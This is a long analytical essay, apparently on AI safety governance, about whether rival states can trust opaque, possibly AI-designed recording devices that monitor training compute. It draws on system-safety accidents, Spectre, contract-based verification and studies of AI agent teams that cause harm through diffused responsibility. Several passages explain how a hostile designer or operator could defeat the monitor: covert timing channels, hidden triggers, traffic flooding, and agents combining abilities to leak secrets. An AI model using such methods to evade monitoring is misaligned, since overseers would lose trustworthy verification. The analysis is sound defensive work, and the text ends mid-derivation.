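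Even a precise question can have an answer that is hard to check. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter replied that people only have to check the program in front of them. Another pointed out that a hostile author may have chosen that program because it is hard to check. People can protect themselves by accepting only programs that are easy to check, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. Buyers of opaque components could set similar rules for designs, though they would reject some good ones.

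In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends his case to everyday goods. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. He and Christiano had argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow some of the room's air outdoors, which draws warm air in from outside. A buyer who holds a hand in front of the vent feels only the cold air. Unlike the medieval builder, who lacked the physics to understand the machine, this buyer mostly doesn't think to check the rest of the room. Wentworth expects the same trouble when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know which properties to examine.

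One commenter answered that Christiano had made only a comparative claim. A refrigerator may have flaws that its owner never notices, but finding those flaws could still be easier than building a better refrigerator. Wentworth replied that one hard-to-check property is enough for his argument if people's survival depends on it.

Wentworth's standard is the relevant one for opaque components. Even if checking the recorder is a thousand times easier than designing it, that doesn't help the two states if they still can't do it. They also can't assume that examples from ordinary research carry over to a hostile designer, who would be trying to make the check fail. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, even though he wasn't trying to deceive them.

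Christiano considered deliberate deception. He thought someone could probably make a chip that only looked useful, but that this would be harder than making a useful one, and that recognising a good argument against the fake would be much easier than producing the fake. If the two states' own engineers found no flaw, a second AI system might still find one and identify an input that produces a wrong fingerprint. The engineers could then run that input through the device and compare the result with their own calculation. If the second system reported nothing, they would have to judge how likely it was to have found and reported a flaw if there were one.

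## The case that safety belongs to the whole system, not to its parts

Even if the two states could be certain that the recording device meets its specification, many safety engineers would still want to know how it behaves in use among guards, inspectors, data centres and governments. They know of accidents in which every part met its specification, and they conclude that nobody can judge a system safe by examining its parts one at a time.

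### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, makes this argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A specification can require behaviour harmful in some circumstances, so a component can cause an accident without failing. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

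One of her cases is a British chemical reactor under computer control. The computer was programmed to sound an alarm and leave the valves as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. It had just added a catalyst and was only starting to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It left the valves as they were, the reactor overheated, and some of the contents escaped into the air. The sensor and the computer had both worked as specified, so more reliable versions would have produced the same accident.

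Conversely, a system can be safe even if its parts often fail, for instance if every failure leaves it in a safe state. This half of Leveson's argument fits Drexler's view that people can organise unreliable components into a trustworthy whole. It also makes evidence about the recorder alone less informative about the plan than either side might hope.

MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* explains why engineers came to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. They could test older, simpler electromechanical machines exhaustively and remove the design errors before use, so only breakdowns were left to cause accidents. Engineers can't test large software systems exhaustively, so some design errors remain when people start using them.

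Leveson also describes the high-pressure steam engines that spread in the first half of the nineteenth century, whose boilers often exploded. Engineers tried adding safety devices, but these failed because the engineers did not understand how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. The guard on the balancing rod worked because engineers could calculate which states were dangerous, which the boiler makers could not do. Anyone who plans to put a guard around an opaque component should worry about the same gap in understanding.

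### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties he considered decisive. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others.

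Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Small, separate failures combine in unfamiliar ways, and the effects spread before the operators can work out what is happening. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. He did not think extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

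The monitoring plan is fairly loosely coupled, because training a large model takes weeks or months and inspectors who find a false record can ask questions before anyone acts on it. But the states could tighten the coupling with a change that looks sensible, such as setting the chips to switch off whenever fingerprints stop arriving, so that no run can continue unrecorded. A fault in the network that carries the fingerprints could then shut down every large data centre in a country, even though the device and the chips had both met their specifications, and the country's government might suspect an attack by its rival.

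### Safety as a control problem

Leveson told the trade magazine Control that safety is "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". She therefore wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, starting with the constraints the whole system must satisfy and asking what enforces each one. A controller, which may be a program, a person or a government agency, receives feedback and uses a model of the situation to choose its commands. An accident can happen even when no part has broken, if the feedback arrives late, the model is wrong, or two controllers send conflicting commands.

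One constraint in the monitoring plan is that each state must learn of a violation early enough to stop it. If the device keeps perfect records but inspectors audit them only twice a year, a three-month training run could finish before anyone looks. Reviewers would not find this problem in the device's specification, because the fault lies in the timing of the audits.

This kind of analysis is partly compatible with the proposal, because people can do it without knowing how the device works inside. But they need to know every way the device and its surroundings affect each other, which may be hard to find out when the component is opaque.

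### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, investigated and concluded in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that the landing software probably shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres above the ground.

The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the leg touched the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software had to give the command. The likely sequence was as follows:

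1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the legs swung out. The jolt made at least one sensor give a false touchdown signal for a few hundredths of a second.
2. The software was already reading the sensors 100 times a second. Two touchdown readings in a row from one leg set a stored value, which meant that the leg had landed.
3. The jolt died away and the sensor returned to normal, but nothing reset the stored value.
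4. About a minute later the radar detected a height of 40 metres, and the software began to act on the touchdown data. It first looked for faulty sensors, meaning any that were signalling touchdown at that moment. None were, so they all passed.
5. The software now had a healthy sensor and a stored touchdown, and it stopped the engines. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 22 metres per second.

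Adding one line of code that resets the stored value at each reading corrects the error. Engineers twice deployed the legs of a similar lander in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times a false signal lasted long enough to have stopped the engines. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm the cause. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes, including surface conditions that exceeded the design's capabilities.

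Leveson uses the loss as an example of an accident without a component failure, since the legs and the software met their requirements. But according to JPL, the requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the touchdown data until shortly before landing. The engineers who wrote the software's specification included the other touchdown requirements but omitted this one. The software therefore met its own specification but not the lander's, and someone who compared the two documents line by line could have found the omission.

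That comparison might not have been enough, because the lander's requirements did not mention the false signals either. Some engineers did know about the signals, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. But the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there when reviewers went through the touchdown code two weeks later. If nobody understands a component, there may be no engineer who could tell reviewers about a problem like this.

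### A circuit that used its surroundings

Engineers could have included the lander's false signal in a specification, but other effects occur at a lower level than they normally specify. These hidden interactions are effects of one component on another, or on the world, that no specification mentions.

One example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex designed using artificial evolution. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996), the circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. Thompson used a chip with a grid of small logic cells that a computer can reconnect, and he let the search use 100 of them. The circuit had no clock. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth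 of a second, so the cells had to measure a time about 100,000 times longer than their own delays. Many people thought this would be impossible.

The search began with 50 random designs. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones of two pitches, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the two pitches. The computer then produced each new generation by combining designs, favoring high scorers, and making small random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output showed no visible errors.

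Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so an engineer simplifying the circuit from its diagram would have removed them. Yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson froze them, and freezing one of them degraded it severely. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic effects.

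The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C it was exposed to during the search, but its output flickered at hotter or colder temperatures. When Thompson moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same type either.

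Thompson's search resembles the way people would choose an opaque component, because it judged each circuit only by its behaviour in tests. A logic cell's specification covers ones and zeros but not faint effects on neighbouring cells. Human engineers rarely depend on such effects because they divide a circuit into parts they can understand and restrict how the parts interact. A very capable AI designer might not need those restrictions. It might still follow them, since most chip designs pass through software that enforces the rules of digital logic, but the two states would have to require this.

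### Spectre

An adversary can also exploit a hidden interaction. In January 2018, researchers at Google and several universities disclosed Spectre, a way to steal data from most of the fast processors then in use.

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next. Suppose a program holds a list and checks that each request is for an item on the list before reading it. While waiting for the result of the check, the processor predicts from past requests that the new one will pass, and reads ahead. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor will predict a pass, and then asks for a location beyond the end of the list that holds one character of a password. The processor reads the character early and uses it to choose which row of a second table to fetch. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, but the row remains in the cache, a small and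 very fast memory. The attacker then measures how long each row takes to read. The cached row is the fastest, and its position reveals the character.

The processor's specification described the values a program would find after each instruction, but not how long the instructions would take. By that standard the processor made no error, and the guessing, the cancelling and the cache all worked as their designers intended. Someone could have written a valid proof from the specification that the program never gives away the password, and the password would still have leaked. Processors that work this way had been on sale for about two decades.

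The recording device could leak secrets in a similar way. Even if every fingerprint is correct, the device could send some a microsecond late, depending on the data inside, and the delays could carry a message to anyone who times them.

### Teams of AI agents

In Drexler's open agency model, many of the components are AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of well-behaved agents always behaves well. Using five of Anthropic's Claude models, it compares a single agent with a team of agents on the same task, where all the agents in the team use the same model and share the same goals.

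In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers chose these goals so that no program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the cases. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

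In the teams, a manager agent divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 points for the two least capable.

Greater capability did not always make the gap wider. In a second task, the agents wrote a program that recommends news articles, and had to choose between attracting more readers and avoiding misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who had tested only single agents, or teams on only one task, could not have predicted these results.

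Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own modules and were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. The difference fell to 4 points when the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The connection was weaker for the news program.

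Telling the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions emphasised the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program. With both measures, teams came close to single agents in nearly every case. The specification alone did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own modules.

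The study is evidence against relying on agents that each review one piece of the work. It doesn't refute the open agency model, in which people oversee the whole. It also doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked tasks on which earlier work had already found teams to be less safe.

Teams may also be able to do things that no member can do alone, which was tsvibt's worry about schemes built from weak components. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who assess models one at a time will underestimate the abilities and risks of a group. Their argument relies mainly on ideas from other fields, such as biology and psychology.

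### Designing interactions out

Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but consider his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only redundancy as a way to make systems safer, and that many better methods make systems simpler. Their main example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them to a few controlled procedures such as handing over an aircraft, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This sacrifices some efficiency, since aircraft could fly closer together. Engineers can also reduce the harm from accidents they didn't foresee, as lifeboats do whatever causes a ship to sink.

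These methods would have prevented some of the cases above. Isolation works well against Spectre, because an attacker whose program runs on a separate computer has no shared cache to time. Isolating the legs from the software could not have saved Mars Polar Lander, because the software needed the sensors to land. In the AI teams, splitting the work into separate modules was part of the problem.

Simpler interfaces would have helped the lander. JPL noted that, in hindsight, it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres. The false signals had ended by the time the lander reached that height, so there would have been none to store. The engineers had started the readings earlier because sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, and this precaution against one interaction helped to create another.

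A clock simplifies the interface between the cells of a circuit, because each cell's output counts only at fixed moments, after brief disturbances have died away. In a later experiment that Gordon and Bentley describe, Thompson gave the search an optional clock signal and tested the circuits under varied conditions. The resulting circuit used the clock and behaved exactly as a digital simulation predicted. For the recording device, a fixed schedule for sending fingerprints would similarly close the timing channel, provided someone checks that the device follows it.

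Wide margins suit interactions that depend on the environment. Thompson also continued evolving his original circuit on five chips kept at the limits of their operating conditions, and found some robustness in four of the five cases. Margins would have been hard to add on the lander. The false signals in JPL's tests lasted up to 33 milliseconds on average, long enough to produce four readings in a row. The software could have waited for a fifth, but five readings take 40 to 50 milliseconds after contact and the engines had to stop within 50, which is tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Margins do little against Spectre, because an attacker can repeat a noisy measurement until the answer is clear.

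Tests of the assembled system come closest to what Leveson asks for. Engineers ran one on Mars Polar Lander in June 1998, deploying the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors' signals from reaching the software. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now worked, but they did not deploy the legs again. JPL thinks a second deployment might have revealed the error. A test engineer found it by accident after the launch, by pressing a touchdown button too early while testing the next lander.

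The AI teams too often left out whole-system tests. Such tests would have been less useful against Spectre, because the processor's outputs were all correct and a tester would have had to think to measure timing. Testing Thompson's circuit on other chips and at other temperatures would have shown that it was fragile, but not why.

The two states can apply most of this to the recording device. They can give it its own power supply, shield it, fix its timetable, and install it at a few sites where inspectors run mock violations to see whether the audits catch them. The wider plan is harder to test in advance. A trial at a few sites would reveal problems with cables and audits but little about evasion, because nobody has much reason to move training to small sites without devices until the limit blocks a run they want.

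## When guarantees about parts add up to a guarantee about the plan

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have worked out conditions under which correct parts make a correct whole. Their method, assume-guarantee reasoning, suits opaque components because it uses only what each part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. It would have caught the problem on Mars Polar Lander, whose software relied on touchdown signals that nobody had guaranteed would be accurate.

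### Contracts and the rule for joining them

A contract specifies what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. The assumptions are necessary because no component works in every setting. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire and may behave bizarrely if the voltage is halfway between.

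Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, define what it means to satisfy a contract. Let *M* be the set of all histories the component can produce, *A* the set of histories in which the assumption holds, and *G* the set in which the guarantee holds. The component satisfies the contract if

*M* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.

In words, the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The component's inner workings do not appear in the formula, so two devices that can produce the same histories satisfy the same contracts, even if one is easy to understand and no engineer can follow the other.

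The formula also allows a component to do anything once its assumption fails. Abadi and Lamport stress that an assumption doesn't constrain the component's surroundings. A keyboard's designer may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the keyboard can't stop anyone from doing so.

Their rule for joining components has three steps, which for a plan come to this:

1. Goal step: if every component keeps its guarantee, the plan reaches its goal.
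2. Assumption step: if every component keeps its guarantee and the outside world is as people assumed, then every component's assumption holds.
3. Component step: every component satisfies its own contract.

If all three steps are sound and the outside world is as people assumed, the plan reaches its goal. People can carry out the goal step and the assumption step by reading the contracts. Only the component step requires evidence about the components. This formalizes the claim that people can understand a strategy without understanding its parts.

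The simplest case has two components, only one of which relies on the other. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for two programs that exchange messages. If program 1 never breaks some property *P* as long as any program it runs with stays within limits *A*, and program 2 always stays within *A*, then the two together never break *P*. This follows because program 2 still stays within *A* when the two run together, so the condition for program 1's guarantee is always met.

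The same work proves the converse, that if two programs together satisfy *P*, some suitable *A* exists. But the proof uses program 2's entire behaviour as *A*. For an opaque component, a full description of its behaviour might be as hard to read as its design. An understood strategy therefore needs an assumption short enough for people to read, and the theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

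### Circular assumptions

The assumption step is harder when components rely on each other. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two small programs. Program C repeatedly copies the number *d* into *c*, and program D repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both numbers start at 0.

C guarantees that *c* is always 0, assuming that *d* is always 0. D guarantees that *d* is always 0, assuming that *c* is always 0. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, so the rule implies that both numbers stay at 0, which is true. If we replace "is always 0" with "is eventually 1", C still satisfies its contract, because if *d* became 1, C would copy it. The same goes for D. The rule now implies that both numbers eventually become 1, which is false because the programs copy zeros forever.

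The two cases differ because "always 0" can only be broken at a definite moment. Computer scientists call a property of this kind a safety property, whether or not anyone's safety is at stake. Let C(*n*) mean that program C has kept its guarantee up to step *n*, and D(*n*) the same for program D. Then:

- C(0) and D(0) are true, because both numbers start at 0.
- If D(*n*) is true, so is C(*n* + 1), and if C(*n*) is true, so is D(*n* + 1).

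By induction, both guarantees hold at every step. For either to fail, one program would have to break its guarantee first, but it would still be bound by that guarantee because the other program would have kept its own until then. This argument doesn't work for "eventually 1", because a program that never reaches 1 doesn't break that guarantee at any particular moment.

The induction needs a slightly stricter contract than the formula above. Suppose the recording device stops working on Monday and the guards abandon their posts on Tuesday. Over the whole week, the device's assumption about the guards was false, so under the formula the device did not breach its contract. Abadi and Lamport therefore require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption, which means the device broke its contract on Monday.

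The monitoring plan could easily contain such a loop. The device might rely on the guards to keep people away from its case, while the guards rely on an alarm in the device to warn them of intruders. This loop is sound if inspectors check both at installation and the guards always arrive before an intruder can disable the alarm. A loop would be unsound if the device sends its records only after the inspectors say they are ready, and the inspectors say so only after the records start to arrive, because both can wait forever without breaking a contract.

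A deadline solves this by making the requirement a safety property. "The device sends its records by noon each day" is a safety property because, if the device fails to send them, the violation is definite at noon. A deadline also prevents a device from satisfying its contract by doing nothing. Without one, a device that stores no fingerprints would meet a requirement never to store a wrong one.

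### A contract for the recording device

The guarantee might be that the device stores the fingerprint *f*(*x*) of every data packet *x* within one second of the packet entering a port, never alters a stored fingerprint, and sends out only the stored fingerprints, at fixed times.

The device can't do this under all conditions. Suppose its designer requires four assumptions to hold, and the two states look for something in the plan that guarantees each one.

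| The device assumes that | Guaranteed by |
|---|---|
| all traffic between the chips, and to the outside, passes through its ports | guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling |
| nobody opens its case | guards and seals |
| power and temperature stay within stated ranges | an ordinary power supply and cooling system |
| no port receives more than 400 gigabits a second | nobody |

Ordinary jobs might never exceed the traffic limit, but the site's operator controls the traffic and is the party the plan is meant to catch. The guards can see a cable but not how much data it carries. If the operator floods the ports during a forbidden training run, the device may drop every packet without breaking its contract. The recording premise then fails even though no component is at fault.

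The states could install network ports that physically can't carry more than 400 gigabits a second, so that a simple part both sides understand provides the missing guarantee. They could also require a device that handles any traffic the cables can carry. The contract for that device would assume less than the old one and guarantee as much. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that such a contract can replace the old one wherever the old one was used, so nobody has to recheck the rest of the plan.

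The states found the gap by comparing two lists, without knowing how the device works. But they depended on the designer to list the limit, and a designer who didn't know of it or concealed it would have left it off. The device would then break its contract under heavy traffic, and the states could learn this only from evidence about the device itself.

No component guarantees the sites premise either, so it remains in the conclusion as an assumption about the outside world.

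### Why confidentiality combines badly

Each state also wants the device to keep the state's secrets. Confidentiality is harder to establish from contracts because it is not a property of a single history.

Suppose every message from the device includes a number that should be random and so reveal nothing. The number could instead be an encrypted copy of the site's secrets, which anyone with the key could read. Any single log of messages could have come from a device that leaks the secrets or from one that doesn't. To tell which, one has to know what the device would have sent if the secrets had been different.

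John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory concludes from this, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994), that a system can lose confidentiality when some of its possible behaviours are removed, even though removing them can't make it do something bad that it never did before. For example, a specification might allow any number in the random field, and a device that always puts a secret there would comply with it in every log. The designer of an opaque component chooses among the behaviours the specification allows, so the states should leave as little choice as possible. If the specification fixes every bit that leaves the device, the operator can recompute the messages and compare them, as in the fingerprinting design by Cankaya and colleagues.

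Connecting two confidential systems can also create a leak that neither had before. Daryl McCullough showed this in the late 1980s, in work including *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). His example, slightly simplified, has two machines that process secret jobs. Anyone may send a machine the public command "cancel". If the machine has no job in progress, it flips a coin to decide whether to publish the notice "nothing to cancel". If it has a job in progress, it publishes nothing.

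Each machine on its own is secure by the definition McCullough was examining, which requires that whatever outsiders see could have occurred with any secret activity. Outsiders who see the notice can't tell whether there were secret jobs, because the machine may have finished them. If they see no notice, the coin may have landed the other way.

Suppose the machines are now connected in a ring, so that each passes its finished jobs to the other and the cancel command reaches both. A secret job that enters the ring circulates forever, and one of the machines is always working on it. If outsiders see both notices, they know that no secret job has entered.

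Both notices appear 25% of the time when there are no secret jobs, but never when a secret job is in the ring. McLean calculated that a malicious program inside could use this difference to signal to the outside at about 0.17 bits per attempt, by submitting or withholding jobs. Yet neither machine leaks anything when run alone if it is fast enough to finish its jobs before the command arrives.

McLean traced the problem to feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that this kind of confidentiality still holds when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for connecting them safely with feedback. Stricter definitions of confidentiality hold under more kinds of connection. McCullough proposed one, restrictiveness, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). McLean's alternative, separability, is simpler but suits only systems in which public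 events have no influence on secret ones.

The recording device can avoid feedback because the inspectors send their challenges to the site's operator and the device needs no messages from them. If the states later let inspectors adjust the device in response to its records, they would create a feedback loop and have to repeat the analysis.

### Universal composability

Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) introduced a more general cryptographic method for building secure systems out of secure parts. The method compares a protocol with an ideal service in which a perfectly trusted party does the job.

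One such job is commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A site's operator might commit to a record today and open it later. The operator cannot change it in between, and inspectors cannot read it early. In the ideal service, the operator gives the record to the trusted party, who tells the inspectors that it has arrived and reveals it only when the operator asks.

The comparison uses an imaginary program *Z*, called the environment, which stands for everything else in the world. *Z* chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can talk to the attacker at any time. At the end it outputs 1 or 0, as a guess about whether it has been dealing with the real protocol or the ideal service. The protocol *π* is universally composable if, for every attacker *𝒜* on the protocol, there is an attacker *𝒮* on the ideal service *F* such that for every *Z* the difference

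| P(*Z* outputs 1 with *π* and *𝒜*) − P(*Z* outputs 1 with *F* and *𝒮*) |

is negligibly small. Any damage an attacker can do to the protocol, some attacker could then also do to the ideal service.

This test is demanding because *Z* and the attacker are in constant contact. Under an earlier definition, *Z* only chose the inputs at the start and read the outputs at the end. Some natural protocols met that definition but failed when an attacker coordinated attacks on two copies running at the same time.

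Canetti's theorem comes closer than any other result to what the proposal's defenders want. It allows people to design and analyse a large system as if it used the ideal service, and then replace each use of the service with the real protocol. No environment can distinguish the two systems, except with negligible probability, even if many copies of the protocol run at once alongside other protocols that nobody knew about in advance. People who understand sealed envelopes could therefore check the strategy and then install an AI-designed protocol they can't follow, provided someone has proved that the protocol passes the comparison.

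Canetti notes in *Treading the Impossible*, a survey of the field, that the theorem requires a protocol's internal subroutines to have no direct contact with the outside, although a later version of the theorem relaxes this condition. The proof also covers only the channels in the mathematical model, so it may not rule out a physical leak such as Spectre's.

Mutual distrust is a more serious obstacle for two rival states. Canetti and Fischlin's *Universally Composable Commitments* proved that two parties cannot build a commitment protocol that passes the test without some trusted set-up. Canetti's survey lists several kinds of set-up that are enough, such as a random string that everyone knows, a registry of keys, or known limits on message delays. The set-up then becomes part of the trusted base, and small flaws in it can matter. Canetti, Pass and shelat's *Cryptography from Sunspots* points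 out that existing security analyses failed if the random string's distribution differed even slightly from the specified one, and it looks for ways to use an imperfect string.

Participants don't need such a set-up if most of them are honest and they have reliable, authenticated communication. Some of the participants can be servers that only help the others, so the two states could ask several neutral countries to run servers. They would then be trusting most of those countries to be honest, which governments may find easier to judge than the origin of a random string.

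### Adding up the chances of failure

Evidence for the component step is rarely perfect, so people need to know how small doubts about many components add up. For any two events,

P(1 or 2) = P(1) + P(2) − P(both) ≤ P(1) + P(2).

Repeating this for *n* components shows that the chance that at least one breaks its contract is at most *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, which is called the union bound. If ten components each break their contracts with probability at most 0.001, the chance that at least one does is at most 0.01.

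When a plan needs every component to work, common causes of failure can't push the risk above the bound of 0.01. If the ten components fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. If they always fail together, it is 0.001. Common causes matter far more when a backup has to work after the main part has failed.

Delahaye and Caillaud prove a slightly stronger result, in which the components' chances of success multiply, but only if each component has its own source of randomness. Without that condition, the guarantee is almost as strong when the components are very reliable. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the union bound to combine three layers of checks on an AI agent, and notes that the bound is informative only if each layer is reliable enough. For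 example, if ten components each work with probability 0.9, the bound on the chance of failure is 1, which is uninformative, whereas independent components would all work with probability of about 0.35.

People also have to count every copy of a component. If 200 sites each had a device with a 0.001 chance of failing in a year, the bound for the devices alone would be 0.2 a year.

Choosing the figure 0.001 takes more care. Delahaye and Caillaud distinguish inputs that vary randomly in a known way from inputs that could be anything, and a component must keep its guarantee for every possible input of the second kind. Traffic chosen by a cheating operator is of that kind. A device that fails on one ordinary day in a thousand might do so because of a hidden trigger, and an operator who knew the trigger could make it fail on the day of the forbidden run. Where operators might cheat, the states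 therefore need the probability that the device has any exploitable weakness, which they can't get from its record in ordinary use.

### Harm without a broken contract

The union bound limits the probability that at least one component breaks its contract. It does not account for incomplete contracts, which can let a plan fail even when every component keeps its guarantee.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a simple version of this for AI agents. Suppose a forbidden result requires two abilities, and each of two agents has only one of them. For example, one agent might be able to read a data centre's secrets, while the other can connect to the outside. Neither can leak the secrets alone, but together they can. Spera, who works for an AI vendor and has filed for a patent on the methods, concludes that checking components individually can't ensure that the whole is safe.

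That conclusion is right about individual checks, but the goal step of assume-guarantee reasoning examines the guarantees together. "Neither agent can leak the secrets alone" doesn't imply "the two agents can't leak them together", so a careful reader would ask for a further guarantee, such as that the first agent sends nothing to the second. Spera's algorithm can quickly find everything a group of agents could do, but it needs a complete list of which abilities combine to produce which others, and that list is hard to write. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools involved a step that needed more than one ability at once. This suggests that such combinations are common, though it doesn't show how many are harmful.

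Components that can write and run their own programs are especially hard to cover with a contract. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Their example is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program stops, runs the dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires knowing whether the first program stops, which no general method can determine. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable, but the computation can still be too large to carry out.

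The recording device isn't an agent of this kind, and the result doesn't prevent people from proving things about particular agents or restricting what agents may do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that checks a proof before it carries out each operation an AI agent requests. The checker doesn't need a model of the agent's reasoning. It avoids Franco and Gershenson's obstacle because it can refuse any request without a valid proof, though this means it also refuses some harmless ones. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) enforces assume-guarantee contracts on the sequence of tools an agent uses, but leaves contracts that combine across several agents to future work. Bensalem and colleagues also list the extension to several agents as an open problem. Contracts are therefore more developed for single AI agents than for the teams in Drexler's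 open agency model.

Hidden interactions are a different problem. The derivation assumes that components affect each other only in the ways the contracts mention, which was not true of the cells in Thompson's evolved circuit. Reasoning about the contracts can't reveal any other effects, so the states have to limit them by physically isolating the components.

### Conditions for leaving a component opaque

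A strategy's argument remains intact when its components are opaque if the following conditions hold:

1. Goal step: people can follow the argument from the components' guarantees to the plan's goal, including what the components could do in combination.
2. Assumption step: for each assumption, people can name the component or the fact about the world that guarantees it, and it doesn't depend on the cooperation of someone who would gain by violating it.
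3. Assumption step, where components rely on each other: the assumptions are safety properties, each guarantee lasts at least one step longer than the assumption behind it, and people have checked the starting state.
4. Component step: people have evidence that each component satisfies its contract, and the evidence covers inputs chosen by an adversary.
5. Component step, for secrets: the definition of confidentiality survives the way the components are connected, and people have counted any trusted set-up as part of the trusted base.
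6. Component step, for remaining doubts: the chances of a broken contract, added up over all components, all copies and the plan's whole duration, come to a risk people are willing to accept.
7. All three steps: physical barriers or other evidence give people good reason to believe that the components affect each other and the world only in ways that the contracts mention.

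## What testing can show about a part nobody understands

Testing suits opaque components because testers need only inputs and a way to recognise a wrong output. The two states have both for the recording device, since their engineers can compute the correct fingerprint for any sample of data. If the device passes every test, how much they learn depends mainly on whether they fear accidental or deliberate faults.

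### Accidental faults

Suppose a component fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. Testers draw *n* inputs at random from that use and see no failures. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, because every input has to miss the fault. The audit formula uses the same expression. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers set this chance to 5%:

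(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

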